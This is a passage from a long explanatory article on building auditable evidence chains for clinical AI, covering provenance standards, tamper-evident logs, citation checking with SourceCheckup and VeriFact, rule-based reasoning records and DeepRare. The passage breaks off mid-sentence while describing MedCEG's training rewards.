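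The Provenance resource then links to a description of the AI system, which gives its version and manufacturer and links to a model card. The Provenance resource also links to the prompt, meaning the instructions and data the model received. A clinician who checks the output is recorded as another agent. According to HL7's change list, changes made after the guide's ballot let systems record how certain an AI inference is, and they make the AIAST label mandatory for whole resources.

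The guide is still new. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) reports that HL7 was working through ballot comments in August 2026. The later build is numbered 1.0.0 and has trial-use status, but HL7 still marks it as not an authorised publication. The guide relies on the system that produced the data to declare that AI was involved, and HL7 makes clear that the guide does not detect AI itself. If software doesn't declare its use of AI, the data will have no AI label.

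### A design built around six questions

Formats like these don't specify what is worth recording. For decision support, the most thorough answer comes from work on the Learning Health System, a vision of healthcare in which researchers use data from routine care and clinicians receive the findings. TRANSFoRm, an EU project that ran from 2010 to 2015, built a diagnostic tool for family doctors on this model. The doctor entered the patient's symptoms and signs, and the tool ranked possible diagnoses by how many of these "cues" matched its evidence base, which covered 78 conditions.

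Curcin and colleagues began with the questions an investigator might ask about a recommendation:

- Which user started the session that led to it?
- How did the system confirm that user's identity?
- Which cues supported the diagnosis?
- Which set of medical evidence did the tool apply?
- Which patients received a diagnosis based on a particular version of that evidence?
- Which versions of the health record and the decision support software were running?

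They then designed "provenance templates", which are PROV graphs with blanks. One covers logging in and another covers making a diagnosis. When either event happens, the software involved sends the missing values to a central server, which fills in the blanks, checks that the graph is valid and stores it. The login software has no information about the diagnostic tool's records, or vice versa, but both templates include the session, so the server can join the records and an investigator can trace a diagnosis to a named user.

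Unlike the other questions, the one about patients starts from a faulty source and traces forward to everyone it affected. Curcin and colleagues show why this is needed using QRISK2, a calculator that British family doctors use to estimate cardiovascular risk. One widely used record system overstated the risk for some patients, which could lead doctors to recommend statins wrongly. The early suspicion was that the error lay in the transfer of data from the record to the calculator, not in the calculator itself. The supplier then had to help practices find the affected patients and reassess them. With a full provenance store, a query could have listed those patients along with the values the calculator received. The same kind of query would find every patient whose creatinine reached the apixaban assistant in the wrong units.

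The team built the server and both templates, and wrote database queries for all six questions. In the evaluation, 34 doctors used the diagnostic tool in 408 consultations with actors playing patients. This showed that the system could capture provenance in conditions close to normal work, but not that the records were complete and accurate. Curcin and colleagues say that checking this would require collecting the same facts by a separate method and comparing the two. They also left whether clinicians benefit from seeing the information to a later study. Templates for tracing how each medical rule entered the evidence base had been designed but not built.

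The diagnosis template also includes an entity for the rules that matched the patient's cues. The diagnostic tool could fill this in accurately because it matched rules, but a language model could only generate a written explanation.

### Making alterations visible

A provenance record is ordinary data, so anyone with enough database access can edit it. *Non-repudiable provenance for clinical decision support systems* (Fairweather, Wittner and colleagues, 2020) identifies the system's creator or owner and an insurer as parties with a motive to do so after a patient is harmed. The standard defence against such edits has four steps.

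1. **Hash each record.** A hash function turns a record of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same record always gives the same hash, but changing 58 to 68 gives a completely different one, and with a good function nobody can feasibly construct another record that matches.

2. **Link the hashes.** The software includes the previous hash when it computes the next one. If $r_i$ is record number $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two pieces of text, then

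$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,r_i)$$

If someone edits the weight, the hashes of that record and every later record change. Removing a record from the middle or reordering the records also breaks the sequence.

3. **Sign the result.** Linking alone does not stop someone who controls the whole log, because they can edit the weight and recompute everything after it. The system therefore signs the hash with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce a new one.

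4. **Get an outside timestamp and deposit the hash elsewhere.** The holder of the key could still rewrite the log and sign it again. An independent timestamping service can certify that a particular hash existed at a particular time, and an independent notary can keep a copy. A rewritten log will no longer match the notary's copy.

Fairweather and colleagues designed a version of this for decision support. For each provenance action, the server builds and signs a token containing identifiers for the patient and the system, a timestamp and the details of the action. The patient receives the signed token with the recommendation. The notary receives only a signed hash of the token, so it holds evidence of the record but no health information. In a dispute, the patient or a representative computes the hash of their token and compares it with the notary's.

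The prototype had three alternative notaries, but it generated its own timestamps instead of getting them from an outside authority. The experiments measured its speed using simulated patients in Consult, a system that helps people manage their treatment after a stroke. The paper reports no attempts to tamper with the records.

These methods protect only what the system wrote down, so they can't reveal that the software never created a record. Fairweather and colleagues stress that the signature shows only that some hardware or software performed a cryptographic operation on someone's behalf, and malware can steal a private key.

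### The 2026 framework

Alu and Oluwadare combine the same elements in their design for a language model that retrieves medical documents before it answers. Patient data stay in the hospital's own storage, and only the hash of each log entry goes to a permissioned ledger, a shared database that approved institutions can add to. The design also logs every change to the library of medical documents, so an auditor could check which revision of the apixaban label the assistant had on 6 October.

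Alu and Oluwadare have so far only proposed the framework, illustrating it with an imagined sepsis case. They plan to test it on benchmark questions, with and without its verification layer, and then with 50 to 60 clinicians.

They expect a permissioned ledger, such as Hyperledger Fabric, to respond in under a second, which looks doubtful. When Fairweather and colleagues used Hyperledger Fabric as the notary for Consult's recommendation service, the server took an average of 7.04 seconds to respond to each call, compared with 1.17 seconds with an append-only file. Those figures come from an unfinished 2020 prototype, and its developers offer them only as a relative comparison, so a modern installation might be much faster. The delay would also matter less if the assistant showed the dose first and wrote to the ledger afterwards, although a crash between the two steps would leave a dose with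 no ledger entry.

Logging patient data as hashes also needs care, because some items, such as body weight, have few plausible values. Anyone who obtains a bare hash of "58 kg" can hash every weight from 30 to 200 kg to find the match. Adding a secret random value to each item before hashing it prevents this. An auditor can use the hash only to confirm a copy of the weight that the hospital has kept.

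### Running the case again

Replay means running the same version of the software on the same inputs to see whether the same output appears. Alu and Oluwadare use "replay" for reading the log, which is a weaker check. A rerun tests whether the record is complete. If the record alone is enough to produce 2.5 mg again, it probably contains everything essential to the calculation.

Replay suits rule-based software. Curcin and colleagues require that identical cues, with the same evidence base and software, always give the same recommendation, and a tester can search stored provenance for cases where they did not. Replay is harder with language models because they usually choose each next word, or part of a word, at random from a set of weighted options. The same chart could therefore lead to 2.5 mg on one run and 5 mg on the next.

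A developer can remove most of the variation by switching off the random draw, or by logging and reusing the number that seeds it. Some variation may remain because processors round numbers as they calculate, and the order of the calculations can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model produces. Replaying the case many times shows how much the output varies, which can't be learned from the original record alone. If 98 of 100 reruns give the original dose of 2.5 mg, that dose was typical of the model. If only 55 do, the model was almost as likely to give a different dose.

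Replay also requires the original model, and many products call a model that runs on another company's servers. That company may update the model without changing its name, alter hidden instructions or filters around it, or retire it. A dispute over a long-term drug may well continue after the model is retired. A hospital can ask for a fixed version in its contract, but once the service closes, replay is possible only if a copy of the model and its surrounding software has been preserved.

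Corrections to the chart cause a subtler failure. Suppose the nurse corrects the weight from 58 kg to 68 kg at noon. With the current chart, the patient meets only the age condition, so a replay will return 5 mg. The reviewer might conclude that the assistant broke the dosing rule at 10:03, when it applied the rule correctly to a wrong weight. The record has to point to version 1 of the weight, and the hospital has to keep that version.

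The last obstacle is that software may process the data between the chart and the model. It may convert units, cut long notes to fit a size limit, search for documents and insert everything into a template. A log of the chart values and the final dose can miss all of this. If a converter turned a creatinine of 1.1 into 97, the log would still show 1.1. Keeping the exact text sent to the model alongside the chart values would let an investigator compare the two and find an error like the one suspected with QRISK2.

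### Storage, privacy and secrecy

Keeping that much detail is expensive, and the storage needed depends on what is recorded. Curcin and colleagues estimate that a practice with eight doctors, each seeing 40 patients a day, would generate about 1,000 diagnosis records daily. Small graph entries on that scale are easy to store, but full prompts that each contain much of a patient's chart take up more space, and scans take up even more.

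HL7 warns that recording the entire process is very verbose and may not be justified after a model's initial period of use. That advice conflicts with the purpose of an evidence chain, because an investigation may come much later. Storing each chart item once and having the log refer to its version would keep the record smaller. Fairweather and colleagues also suggest keeping only the steps and values needed to rebuild a provenance graph, and rebuilding it when someone asks for it.

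Copying a prompt also copies the patient's health data, often into a system with different access rules from the chart. Curcin reports that the provenance logs in TRANSFoRm's clinical trials held the identifier of each study form but not the patient data on it. This protects privacy, but the log then depends on another system to keep the form unchanged. Ledgers are designed to prevent deletion, so a hospital that puts patient data on one may be unable to erase that data when the law requires it.

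Developers have their own reason to resist full logging, because the instructions they give a model may be a large part of what they sell. HL7 advises protecting model cards that contain information the public should not see. Hashing is a partial compromise. The developer deposits a hash of the instructions when the system goes into use, and shows the text only to a court or regulator if a dispute arises. An inspector can then check the text against the hash to confirm that it is the original, provided the developer has kept it.

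### Supplied, but not necessarily relied on

A record can be complete and accurate without showing whether an input affected the output. Suppose the hospital and the developer keep every version, log the exact prompt, deposit the hashes and preserve the model, but the assistant uses the faulty model described earlier, which gives 2.5 mg to everyone over 80. The signatures are valid, the hashes match, and every replay returns 2.5 mg. The graph still contains the line `used(dosing_run, weight_58kg)`, which is true because "used" in PROV means that the activity took the weight as an input. An investigator can be confident that the assistant supplied a weight of 58 kg to the model at 10:02, but cannot tell from the record whether the weight had any effect on the dose.

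## Linking each claim to the patient record and the medical literature

Even a complete provenance record can't show that the assistant's sentences agree with the label and the chart. Each claim in the answer also needs a pointer to a specific passage or value, and a person or program has to check that the claim follows from it.

### From a question to a cited answer

A language model can answer a medical question from what it learned in training, but that answer isn't tied to a particular document. Retrieval-augmented generation gives the model documents before it answers. Suppose the clinician asks the dosing assistant what dose of apixaban the 82-year-old should take.

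The software first turns the question into a search, often adding facts from the chart such as the atrial fibrillation. Misreading an abbreviation can send the search to the wrong guidelines. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. Alu and Oluwadare therefore propose matching each term to a standard medical vocabulary before searching.

The software searches a collection of documents chosen in advance, such as drug labels, guidelines and trial reports. Alu and Oluwadare want each item to carry an edition, an evidence grade and, if the underlying studies left out important groups of patients, a warning. Dates and editions let the software limit the search to the text in force on 6 October. Without them, an old apixaban label may match the question as well as the current one does.

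Most documents are too long to handle whole, so the software cuts them into passages. It converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question too, and ranks the passages by a measure such as

$$\text{similarity}(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\|q\|\,\|p\|}$$

where $q$ and $p$ are the lists for the question and the passage. A value near 1 means that the two are close in meaning. For dosing, that is a loose guide. The passage on apixaban after a hip replacement will probably score almost as high as the one on atrial fibrillation. Many systems therefore add a search for exact words, and some use a second model to read the best candidates alongside the question and reorder them.

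The software passes only the few top-ranked passages to the language model, so where the text is split affects what the model receives. If one passage ends at "at least two of the following characteristics", the model may receive the rule without its thresholds and fill them in from its training. The model also won't receive the warning about prosthetic heart valves if the passage containing it ranks just below the cut-off.

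The model then gets the question, the patient's data and the numbered passages, with an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them. The instruction doesn't guarantee that the model will do so, although developers can train a model to keep to the retrieved text.

*A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (2026) compares three ways of attaching citations to answers about a hospital stay, where every answer must cite specific sentences in the patient's notes. The model can cite as it writes, add citations after writing the answer, or answer only from sentences chosen beforehand. Choosing the evidence first at least allows the answer to depend on it, whereas citations added afterwards are chosen to agree with an answer already written.

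### Pointing into the patient's record

Claims about the patient need the same treatment, with the patient's chart as the source. Claims about age, weight or creatinine are easy to link and check because the chart stores these values directly. The assistant can cite a specific version of the entry, and ordinary code can compare the number, unit and date without a language model.

Much of a chart is free text, and a claim such as "the patient has atrial fibrillation" may rest on one sentence in a cardiology letter. The software has to find that sentence among hundreds of notes, and it should also record the note's date and the author's role. A diagnosis in a specialist's letter deserves more weight than a suspected diagnosis in a triage note.

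Claims of absence are even harder to link to a source. The apixaban patient's chart has no current medicines list and no statement that the patient takes no interacting drugs. The chain can accurately record only that the assistant searched the chart at 10:02 and found no such list. That search supports writing "no interacting drugs found", but not "no interacting drugs".

### Checking support, one claim at a time

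A sentence can be partly right, so the checker first splits the answer into single claims. For example, "The patient is 82 and weighs 58 kg" contains two claims, one about age and one about weight. The checker then fetches the passage cited for each claim and judges whether it entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. A clinician or a second language model can make this judgement.

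Suppose the assistant's answer splits into eight claims. The answer, the citations and the trial below are invented, and the example assumes that the 2021 label gives the same advice on ketoconazole as the current one.

| Claim | Citation | Does the cited text support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is 82 | Registration record | Yes |
| The patient weighs 58 kg | Ward scale, 6 October | Yes |
| Creatinine is 1.1 mg/dL | Hospital laboratory, 5 October | Yes |
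| The patient takes no interacting drugs | Cardiology letter, 12 March | No, the letter doesn't mention medicines |
| With two of the three conditions, the dose is 2.5 mg twice daily | Label of April 2025, section 2.1 | Yes |
| A patient on 2.5 mg should avoid ketoconazole | Label of 2021 | Yes, but the edition is out of date |
| At this age, 2.5 mg causes fewer bleeds than 5 mg | Trial of apixaban against warfarin | No, the trial did not compare the two doses |
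| Kidney function is stable | None | No |

Two figures summarise the result:

$$\frac{\text{claims with support}}{\text{all claims}}=\frac{5}{8}=62.5\%\qquad \frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}=\frac{5}{7}\approx 71\%$$

The uncited claim about kidney function lowers the first figure but not the second. If the checker also requires the current edition, the figures fall to 4/8 (50%) and 4/7 (57%). An entailment check alone can't detect the outdated citation, because the old label does contain the advice, so the checker also has to compare dates. If the two editions differed, the entailment check would do real harm by passing advice that the FDA had since changed.

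A developer could raise both figures to 100% by deleting the three claims that failed and updating the label, but the answer would then no longer address interacting drugs. It would be better to replace the false claim with a true one, that the chart has no current medicines list.

Published percentages depend heavily on which of these counts the researchers chose. In *The Effectiveness of a Custom AI Chatbot for Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2025), the chatbot answered 44 questions and cited a source in 32 of its responses. Reviewers judged the source appropriate in 30 of them, which is 94% of the responses that cited a source but only 68% of all responses.

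### SourceCheckup

The largest of the medical citation studies here is SourceCheckup, an automated version of this check. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) took 1,200 web pages, 400 each from the Mayo Clinic's patient pages, UpToDate (a reference work for clinicians) and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. GPT-4 wrote a question from each page. Five models answered the questions and listed their sources. GPT-4 then split the answers into statements and compared every statement with every source in the same answer.

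| Model | Links that work | Statements with support | Answers with every statement supported | Working links that support nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% | 4% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% | 44% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% | 65% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% | 65% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% | 68% |

The four models without web search had to produce web addresses from memory, and many of those links were dead. In a sample of 250 dead links per model, the Internet Archive had copies of at most 6.5%, so few were old pages that had since moved, and the models had probably made up most of the rest.

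Web search almost eliminated dead links, but about 31% of statements still lacked support. This is hard to reconcile with Alu and Oluwadare's expectation that retrieval will give every assertion a known source "by construction". Doctors reviewed 110 of the statement-source pairs from the model with web search that GPT-4 had marked as unsupported, and agreed that 105 were unsupported. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may have mixed the retrieved text with what it had learned in training.

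The searching model gave no sources in more than 20% of its answers, even when told to, and the 54% figure counts those answers as failures. Excluding them, the share of answers with full support works out at 68% or a little more. A missing citation is also less dangerous than a misleading one, because the clinician can see that it is missing.

Support also varied with the kind of question. The searching model's sources fully supported nearly 80% of its answers to Mayo Clinic questions but only around 30% of its answers to Reddit questions. A Mayo Clinic question can usually be answered from one page, while the Reddit questions were more open-ended and needed several sources. Questions about a real patient with three illnesses and an incomplete chart are probably more like the Reddit questions.

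Wu and colleagues could not always tell which source went with which statement, so they leniently passed a statement if any source in the answer supported it. By that rule, the ketoconazole claim would pass even if its own citation led to the wrong document, because the current label appears elsewhere in the answer.

These models are now old, and current ones may well do better. The final version of the study, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. The newer GPT-4o with web search did about as well as its predecessor. Roughly 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

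Work from 2026 mostly accepts this finding and looks for ways to fix the problem. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (2026) argues that retrieval leaves false statements in answers, and that each claim in a long answer needs to be validated, traced and corrected separately. Such a system would send the claim about bleeding back for revision before the clinician saw it, rather than only scoring the finished answer.

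### VeriFact

VeriFact checks claims against the patient's chart, as SourceCheckup does with medical literature. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) tested VeriFact on hospital discharge summaries. The software splits a summary into claims and all the patient's other notes into facts. For each claim, it retrieves up to 50 of those facts. A language model then labels the claim "supported" if the chart fully backs it, "not supported" if the chart contradicts it or backs only part of it, and "not addressed" if the chart doesn't mention it.

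In one example, a language model wrote in a summary that a 77-year-old man needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. He did have septic shock and a breathing tube, but according to the nursing notes, staff put in the tube for a procedure. VeriFact marked the claim "not supported". A reader skimming the summary would very likely have missed the mistake, because the false reason is medically plausible.

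The test used 13,290 statements about 100 intensive-care patients, taken from summaries by the original doctors and from new ones written by a language model. Three clinicians judged each statement against the chart, and other physicians settled the disagreements. The 25 clinicians who took part spent 1,618 hours on the work, or more than two minutes per judgement. Few hospitals could pay for that on every AI-written note, which is the main argument for automating the check.

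Retrieval made the biggest difference to the results. VeriFact's verdicts matched the clinicians' more often when it retrieved more facts, and agreement was still rising at 50 facts. Agreement was also higher when it searched the patient's whole record instead of only the current admission. A claim can fail the check just because the software didn't find the right note.

Splitting text into claims can introduce errors. One summary listed several tests and then several conditions that they had ruled out. The language model extracted the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eyes, though that test does not examine the eyes. Checking whole sentences avoids this error, but a sentence with two claims may need a separate verdict for each.

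### How far to trust the automated judge

In both studies a language model decided what counted as support, so the results depend on its judgement. Wu and colleagues had three doctors judge 284 pairs of statements and sources, and found GPT-4 about as reliable as one more doctor. It agreed with individual doctors between 81% and 88% of the time, while the doctors agreed with each other between 83% and 88% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the doctors 88% of the time, above the 85% average for two doctors, but a majority vote is easier to agree with than a single doctor because it cancels out individual slips.

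On single claims, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' consensus about as often as clinicians agreed with each other (88.8% and 88.5%). On whole sentences, it agreed more often (92.7% and 84.7%). The software had an advantage in both comparisons, because it was measured against a consensus while the clinicians were measured against each other. The abstract suggests that the software surpasses the average clinician, but it compares the software's 92.7% for whole sentences with the clinicians' 88.5% for single claims.

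High overall agreement also hides disagreement about the claims that matter most. Most claims in the AI-written summaries were correct, and clinicians readily agreed on those. Among single claims that at least one clinician had marked "not supported", agreement fell to 34%. Selecting disputed claims is bound to lower that figure, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.09, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. There may be no firm human standard for judging the software on these claims.

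VeriFact was also poor at separating its two negative verdicts, and tended to choose "not supported" where clinicians chose "not addressed". If the chart contradicts the claim that the apixaban patient takes no interacting drugs, a clinician would need to correct the answer and perhaps the prescription, whereas if the chart doesn't address the claim, the clinician would need to ask the patient.

Small error rates also add up over a chain. If a judge is right about each claim 88% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it judges all eight apixaban claims correctly is $0.88^8$, or about 36%. An automated judge is useful for comparing systems over thousands of answers or showing a clinician which claims to check first, but it is much less reliable for confirming that one chain has no unsupported claims.

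A judge may also rate text from its own model too leniently. Wu and colleagues checked for this and found that their judge agreed with doctors about as often on text from Claude (89%) as on text from GPT-4 (88%). Chung and colleagues used only one Llama model to write, split and judge the summaries, so their study can't rule out this bias.

### Good scores on bad evidence

Checking a citation requires confirming both that the source is real and that it contains the claim. In *Prompt matters* (2024), an evaluation of chatbots on a urological disease, reviewers checked these separately. Some citations led to real sources that lacked the claim, and others paired a false reference with a link that did contain it. The first fault is harder to notice, because a clinician who opens a citation and finds a genuine FDA document may stop there.

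Even a careful check can miss selective citation. Suppose the apixaban patient has a prosthetic heart valve. The assistant could cite section 2.1 of the label for the dose and leave out the passage that advises against apixaban for such patients. Every claim in the answer would be supported, but the recommendation would be wrong. Entailment checks test only the claims that are present, and Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact doesn't detect omissions. Two partial remedies are to list the passages that the system retrieved but did not cite, and to run a second search for reasons not to give the drug.

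Sources can also disagree. Suppose the hospital has an old protocol that reduces the apixaban dose for everyone over 80. For the 84-year-old who weighs 75 kg and has healthy kidneys, the assistant could answer 5 mg and cite the label, or answer 2.5 mg and cite the protocol, and either answer would score 100%. Edition dates and evidence grades help a clinician choose between them, but only if the assistant shows both documents. The hospital also has to decide in advance which source takes priority.

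The simplest reason for sources to disagree is that some are older than others. In a small test in *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine* (2026), GPT-4o cited guidelines from 2022 and 2023, while Gemini 2.5 Flash relied mostly on guidelines from 2021 and 2022. DeepSeek-R1 cited the most recent guidelines, but it also cited a paper that does not appear to exist.

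*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) adds a third criterion for sources. A source should exist, support the claim, and be adequate for the particular user and decision. A trial in 60-year-olds might support a general statement about apixaban but be a poor basis for treating an 82-year-old, so the percentage of claims that are supported doesn't measure adequacy.

The chart can be wrong as well. VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, including mistakes in earlier notes that a clinician has corrected in a later one. If three doctors copy a mistyped weight into their notes, the software finds four entries that agree, although all four come from one measurement. Only a link back to the original entry would reveal this. When a patient is new to the hospital and has almost no record, VeriFact labels true statements "not addressed".

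### Ask Eolas

A system can avoid conflicts between sources by searching only one. Clinicians use the Eolas app, available in about 80% of hospitals in England, to read their own hospital's guidelines. Ask Eolas, a pilot feature of the app, lets them ask questions in ordinary language. It searches only the hospital's antibiotic guidelines and gives a short answer with links to the relevant sections.

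Waldock, Gilchrist and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing quality of antimicrobial prescribing through ‘Ask Eolas’ (language model)*, tested Ask Eolas in a simulation at a large London teaching hospital. They randomly assigned 45 doctors, pharmacists and prescribing nurses, 15 to each group, to use Ask Eolas, the ordinary app or the guidelines as PDF files. A prescription counted as accurate only if it matched the guidelines on drug, route, dose, duration and local resistance patterns, so prescribing nine days of treatment instead of ten was an error.

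All 15 prescriptions in the Ask Eolas group were accurate, compared with nine in the app group and seven in the PDF group. Most errors in the PDF group were in dose or duration, often because people had misread a complicated flowchart. A tool that finds the right line and restates it plainly would probably help prevent such misreadings.

The evidence is encouraging but limited. The paper reports p-values below 0.001 for both comparisons, whereas Fisher's exact test on the published counts gives about 0.017 against the app and 0.002 against the PDFs. Both differences are still unlikely to be due to chance, but the one with the app is much less certain than the paper suggests. Following the guidelines was also correct in the cases tested, so the study could not show what happens when a patient needs something else. Participants using Ask Eolas had to make their own decision before seeing its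 recommendation, which gave them a second look at the case. The paper describes no such step for the other groups.

Ask Eolas receives no patient data, so its answers link only to guidelines, not to the patient record. Participants liked the links, and one said they "helped me trust the answer". Waldock and colleagues did not measure whether the linked sections supported the answers. The accurate prescriptions suggest that the answers were good, but a clinician can prescribe correctly from a good answer even if its link goes to the wrong section.

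## Building the reasoning steps between evidence and recommendation

Even when its links to the label and the chart are correct, an evidence chain needs intermediate steps to show how the system got from a weight of 58 kg and the two-of-three rule to a dose of 2.5 mg. The steps a rule-based program displays can be the calculation itself, but a language model writes its steps as text, which may not accurately describe how it calculated the dose.

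### Rules that keep their own record

The classic rule-based system in medicine is MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s to help doctors identify the bacteria behind serious infections and choose antibiotics. It held several hundred if-then rules. A typical rule was that if an organism had a particular stain, shape and need for oxygen, then it belonged to a certain group, with a stated degree of confidence.

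MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could identify it, then for the facts those rules needed, and it asked the doctor for any fact it could not work out. Instead of answering, the doctor could type "why", and MYCIN would display the rule it was trying to apply, the conditions already established and the one it still had to check. The doctor could also type "how" to see the rules that had produced a conclusion, then do the same for each condition in those rules, back to the facts entered at the start.

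An apixaban program of this kind might ask for the patient's weight. If the user asked why, it would display the dosing rule and show that the age condition was met and the weight condition not yet checked. If the user later asked how it reached 2.5 mg, it would list the same rule with the patient's age of 82 and weight of 58 kg.

A modern program can keep the same kind of record in a few lines:

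```
met = []
if age >= 80:          met.append("age 80 or over")
if weight_kg <= 60:    met.append("weight 60 kg or less")
if creatinine >= 1.5:  met.append("creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more")

dose = 2.5 if len(met) >= 2 else 5
print(dose, "mg twice daily. Conditions met:", met)
```

The program uses the list `met` both to set the dose and to print the reasons, so it can't print a condition that didn't count or leave out one that did. If a developer writes the explanation separately, someone may later change a threshold in the code and forget to update the explanation.

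A record can accurately show how the code reached a dose even if the code's rule is wrong. Suppose the programmer typed `< 60` instead of `<= 60`. An 82-year-old with healthy kidneys who weighs exactly 60 kg would get 5 mg, and the record would correctly omit the weight condition because the code didn't count it as met. A reviewer who compared the record with the label could find the mistake. The code also never checks for a prosthetic heart valve or an antifungal prescription, so the record won't mention either.

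The record also doesn't include the reason for a rule. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, gave the example of a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug stains growing teeth, but the rule didn't include that reason, so MYCIN could not help a doctor judge when to make an exception. To provide the reason, a chain needs a link to the medical source.

### A language model reads and a rule decides

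Rules need structured inputs, but much of a chart is free text. In a hybrid system, a language model extracts the age, weight and creatinine from the chart, and fixed code calculates the dose.

Language models are unreliable at the second job. MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can calculate clinical quantities from a patient description. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 44.9% for Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and 76% for the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models probably do better, but code with the right formula and inputs calculates correctly every time. However, some of the models' mistakes will have come from misreading the description, which a hybrid doesn't prevent.

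Errors can enter a hybrid at four points:

| Point | Example | Result | What a reviewer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a value | The model takes the January weight of 63 kg | 5 mg instead of 2.5 mg | An old date beside the weight |
| Filling a gap | The model finds no creatinine and supplies a normal one, for an 82-year-old who weighs 75 kg and has a true value of 1.9 | 5 mg instead of 2.5 mg | A creatinine with no laboratory entry behind it |
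| Choosing the rule | The model records "hip replacement" as the reason for treating an 84-year-old who weighs 75 kg, has healthy kidneys and needs apixaban for atrial fibrillation | 2.5 mg instead of 5 mg | The wrong reason for treatment |
| Writing up the result | The code returns 2.5 mg for the original patient, and the model adds "because of poor kidney function" | The right dose with a false reason | Nothing wrong, unless the code's own record is also on the screen |

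The first three errors are fairly easy to catch if the chain links every extracted value to its place in the chart. The reviewer only needs to know that the model picked 63 kg, not why. The fourth error brings back the problem the hybrid was supposed to solve. Developers can avoid it by printing the code's own record instead of the model's paraphrase.

This design works only for decisions that already have written rules. There is no short formula, for example, for diagnosing a rare disease from several pages of symptoms.

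### DeepRare

DeepRare tackles that problem with a language model that directs more than 40 specialised tools and knowledge sources. It accepts free text, standard symptom terms or genetic data and returns a ranked list of probable diseases, according to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*. The system proposes diseases, checks them against evidence and revises the list. Each diagnosis comes with a chain that cites its sources.

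Some steps in DeepRare's chain record actions the software took, such as searching for a gene variant, and a log can confirm them. But the language model writes the judgement that the findings favour one disease over another. The chain therefore reflects the system's computation less closely than a hybrid system's chain does, because code makes the final decision in a hybrid.

*An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (Zhao, Wu, Fan et al., 2026) reports that DeepRare, working from standard symptom terms, ranked the correct disease first in 57.18% of cases on average, almost 24 percentage points ahead of the next best method. In 168 cases that combined different kinds of patient data, it did so 69.1% of the time, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser, an established tool that uses genetic data.

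Specialists gave DeepRare's references a score of 95.4%, judging whether each one was reliable and directly relevant to the diagnosis, according to *AI Tool Sets New Standard in Diagnosing Rare Diseases*. Zhao and colleagues describe this result in their abstract as agreement on the "reasoning chains". The preprint, *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2025), presents it as confirmation that the intermediate steps are medically valid. A score for references can't establish that. For example, a reliable article on Wilson disease may be relevant to a patient with a tremor, even though the step from the article to the patient is wrong.

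In the Shanghai government's *Shanghai scientists develop pioneering AI system for rare disease diagnosis* (2026), the researchers claim that the chain lets doctors understand why the system made a diagnosis, but the ratings did not test whether it does. BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) calls the work a conceptual advance but says its clinical impact "remains to be proven".

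### Training a model to write better steps

*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into methods that retrain the model and methods that add instructions, searches or tools without retraining it. DeepRare mainly uses the second approach. MedCEG, FaithMed and MedAgent-R1 retrain the model with reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each question, a scoring rule called a reward grades them, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. For exam questions, the simplest reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a correct answer reached by careful reasoning. The three systems each add a score for the written steps.

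All three were tested mainly on exam-style questions, which are a limited guide to clinical work. Ren and colleagues built a test from real hospital data and found a clear gap between models' exam scores and their accuracy on clinical decisions.

### MedCEG

Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCEG*, give the model a map of the reasoning to reproduce. They built the maps in four stages:

1. They collected questions from medical exams, published case reports and the journal JAMA, and kept those that a small Llama model got right in fewer than half of 16 attempts.
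2. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rationale and an answer for each question. The team kept the first of up to four attempts that reached the known answer.
3. Three other models broke the rationale into triplets such as "biopsy, confirms, breast cancer". A triplet entered the graph if at least two of the models had extracted it.
4. One of those three models found the point in the graph closest in meaning to the correct answer. An algorithm then traced back everything that led there and removed shortcuts, so that if A leads to B and B leads to C, the direct arrow from A to C disappears.

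The result is a "critical evidence graph" for each of about 10,000 cases. For the apixaban patient, the graph would lead from the age of 82 and the weight of 58 kg to the two dose-reduction conditions they meet, then to a count of two, then to the 2.5 mg dose. The algorithm would delete any arrow straight from "age 82" to "2.5 mg", the shortcut taken by the faulty model that gives 2.5 mg to everyone over 80. A model trained on these graphs could still use that shortcut internally.

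The graphs reconstruct good reasoning; they don't record how anyone reached the answer. Gemini's rationales were kept only if they reached the known answer, and the models extracting triplets were also instructed to add clinically essential steps missing from the text, such as a biopsy between a lump and a cancer diagnosis. The content still seems medically reasonable. An automated check of a sample of 1,000 rationales found that they contained 82% of the key reasoning from the original case reports.

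Training started with examples in which a model had rewritten the graphs as prose. Reinforcement learning followed, with rewards for the right answer and the right format, and a third for the reasoning:

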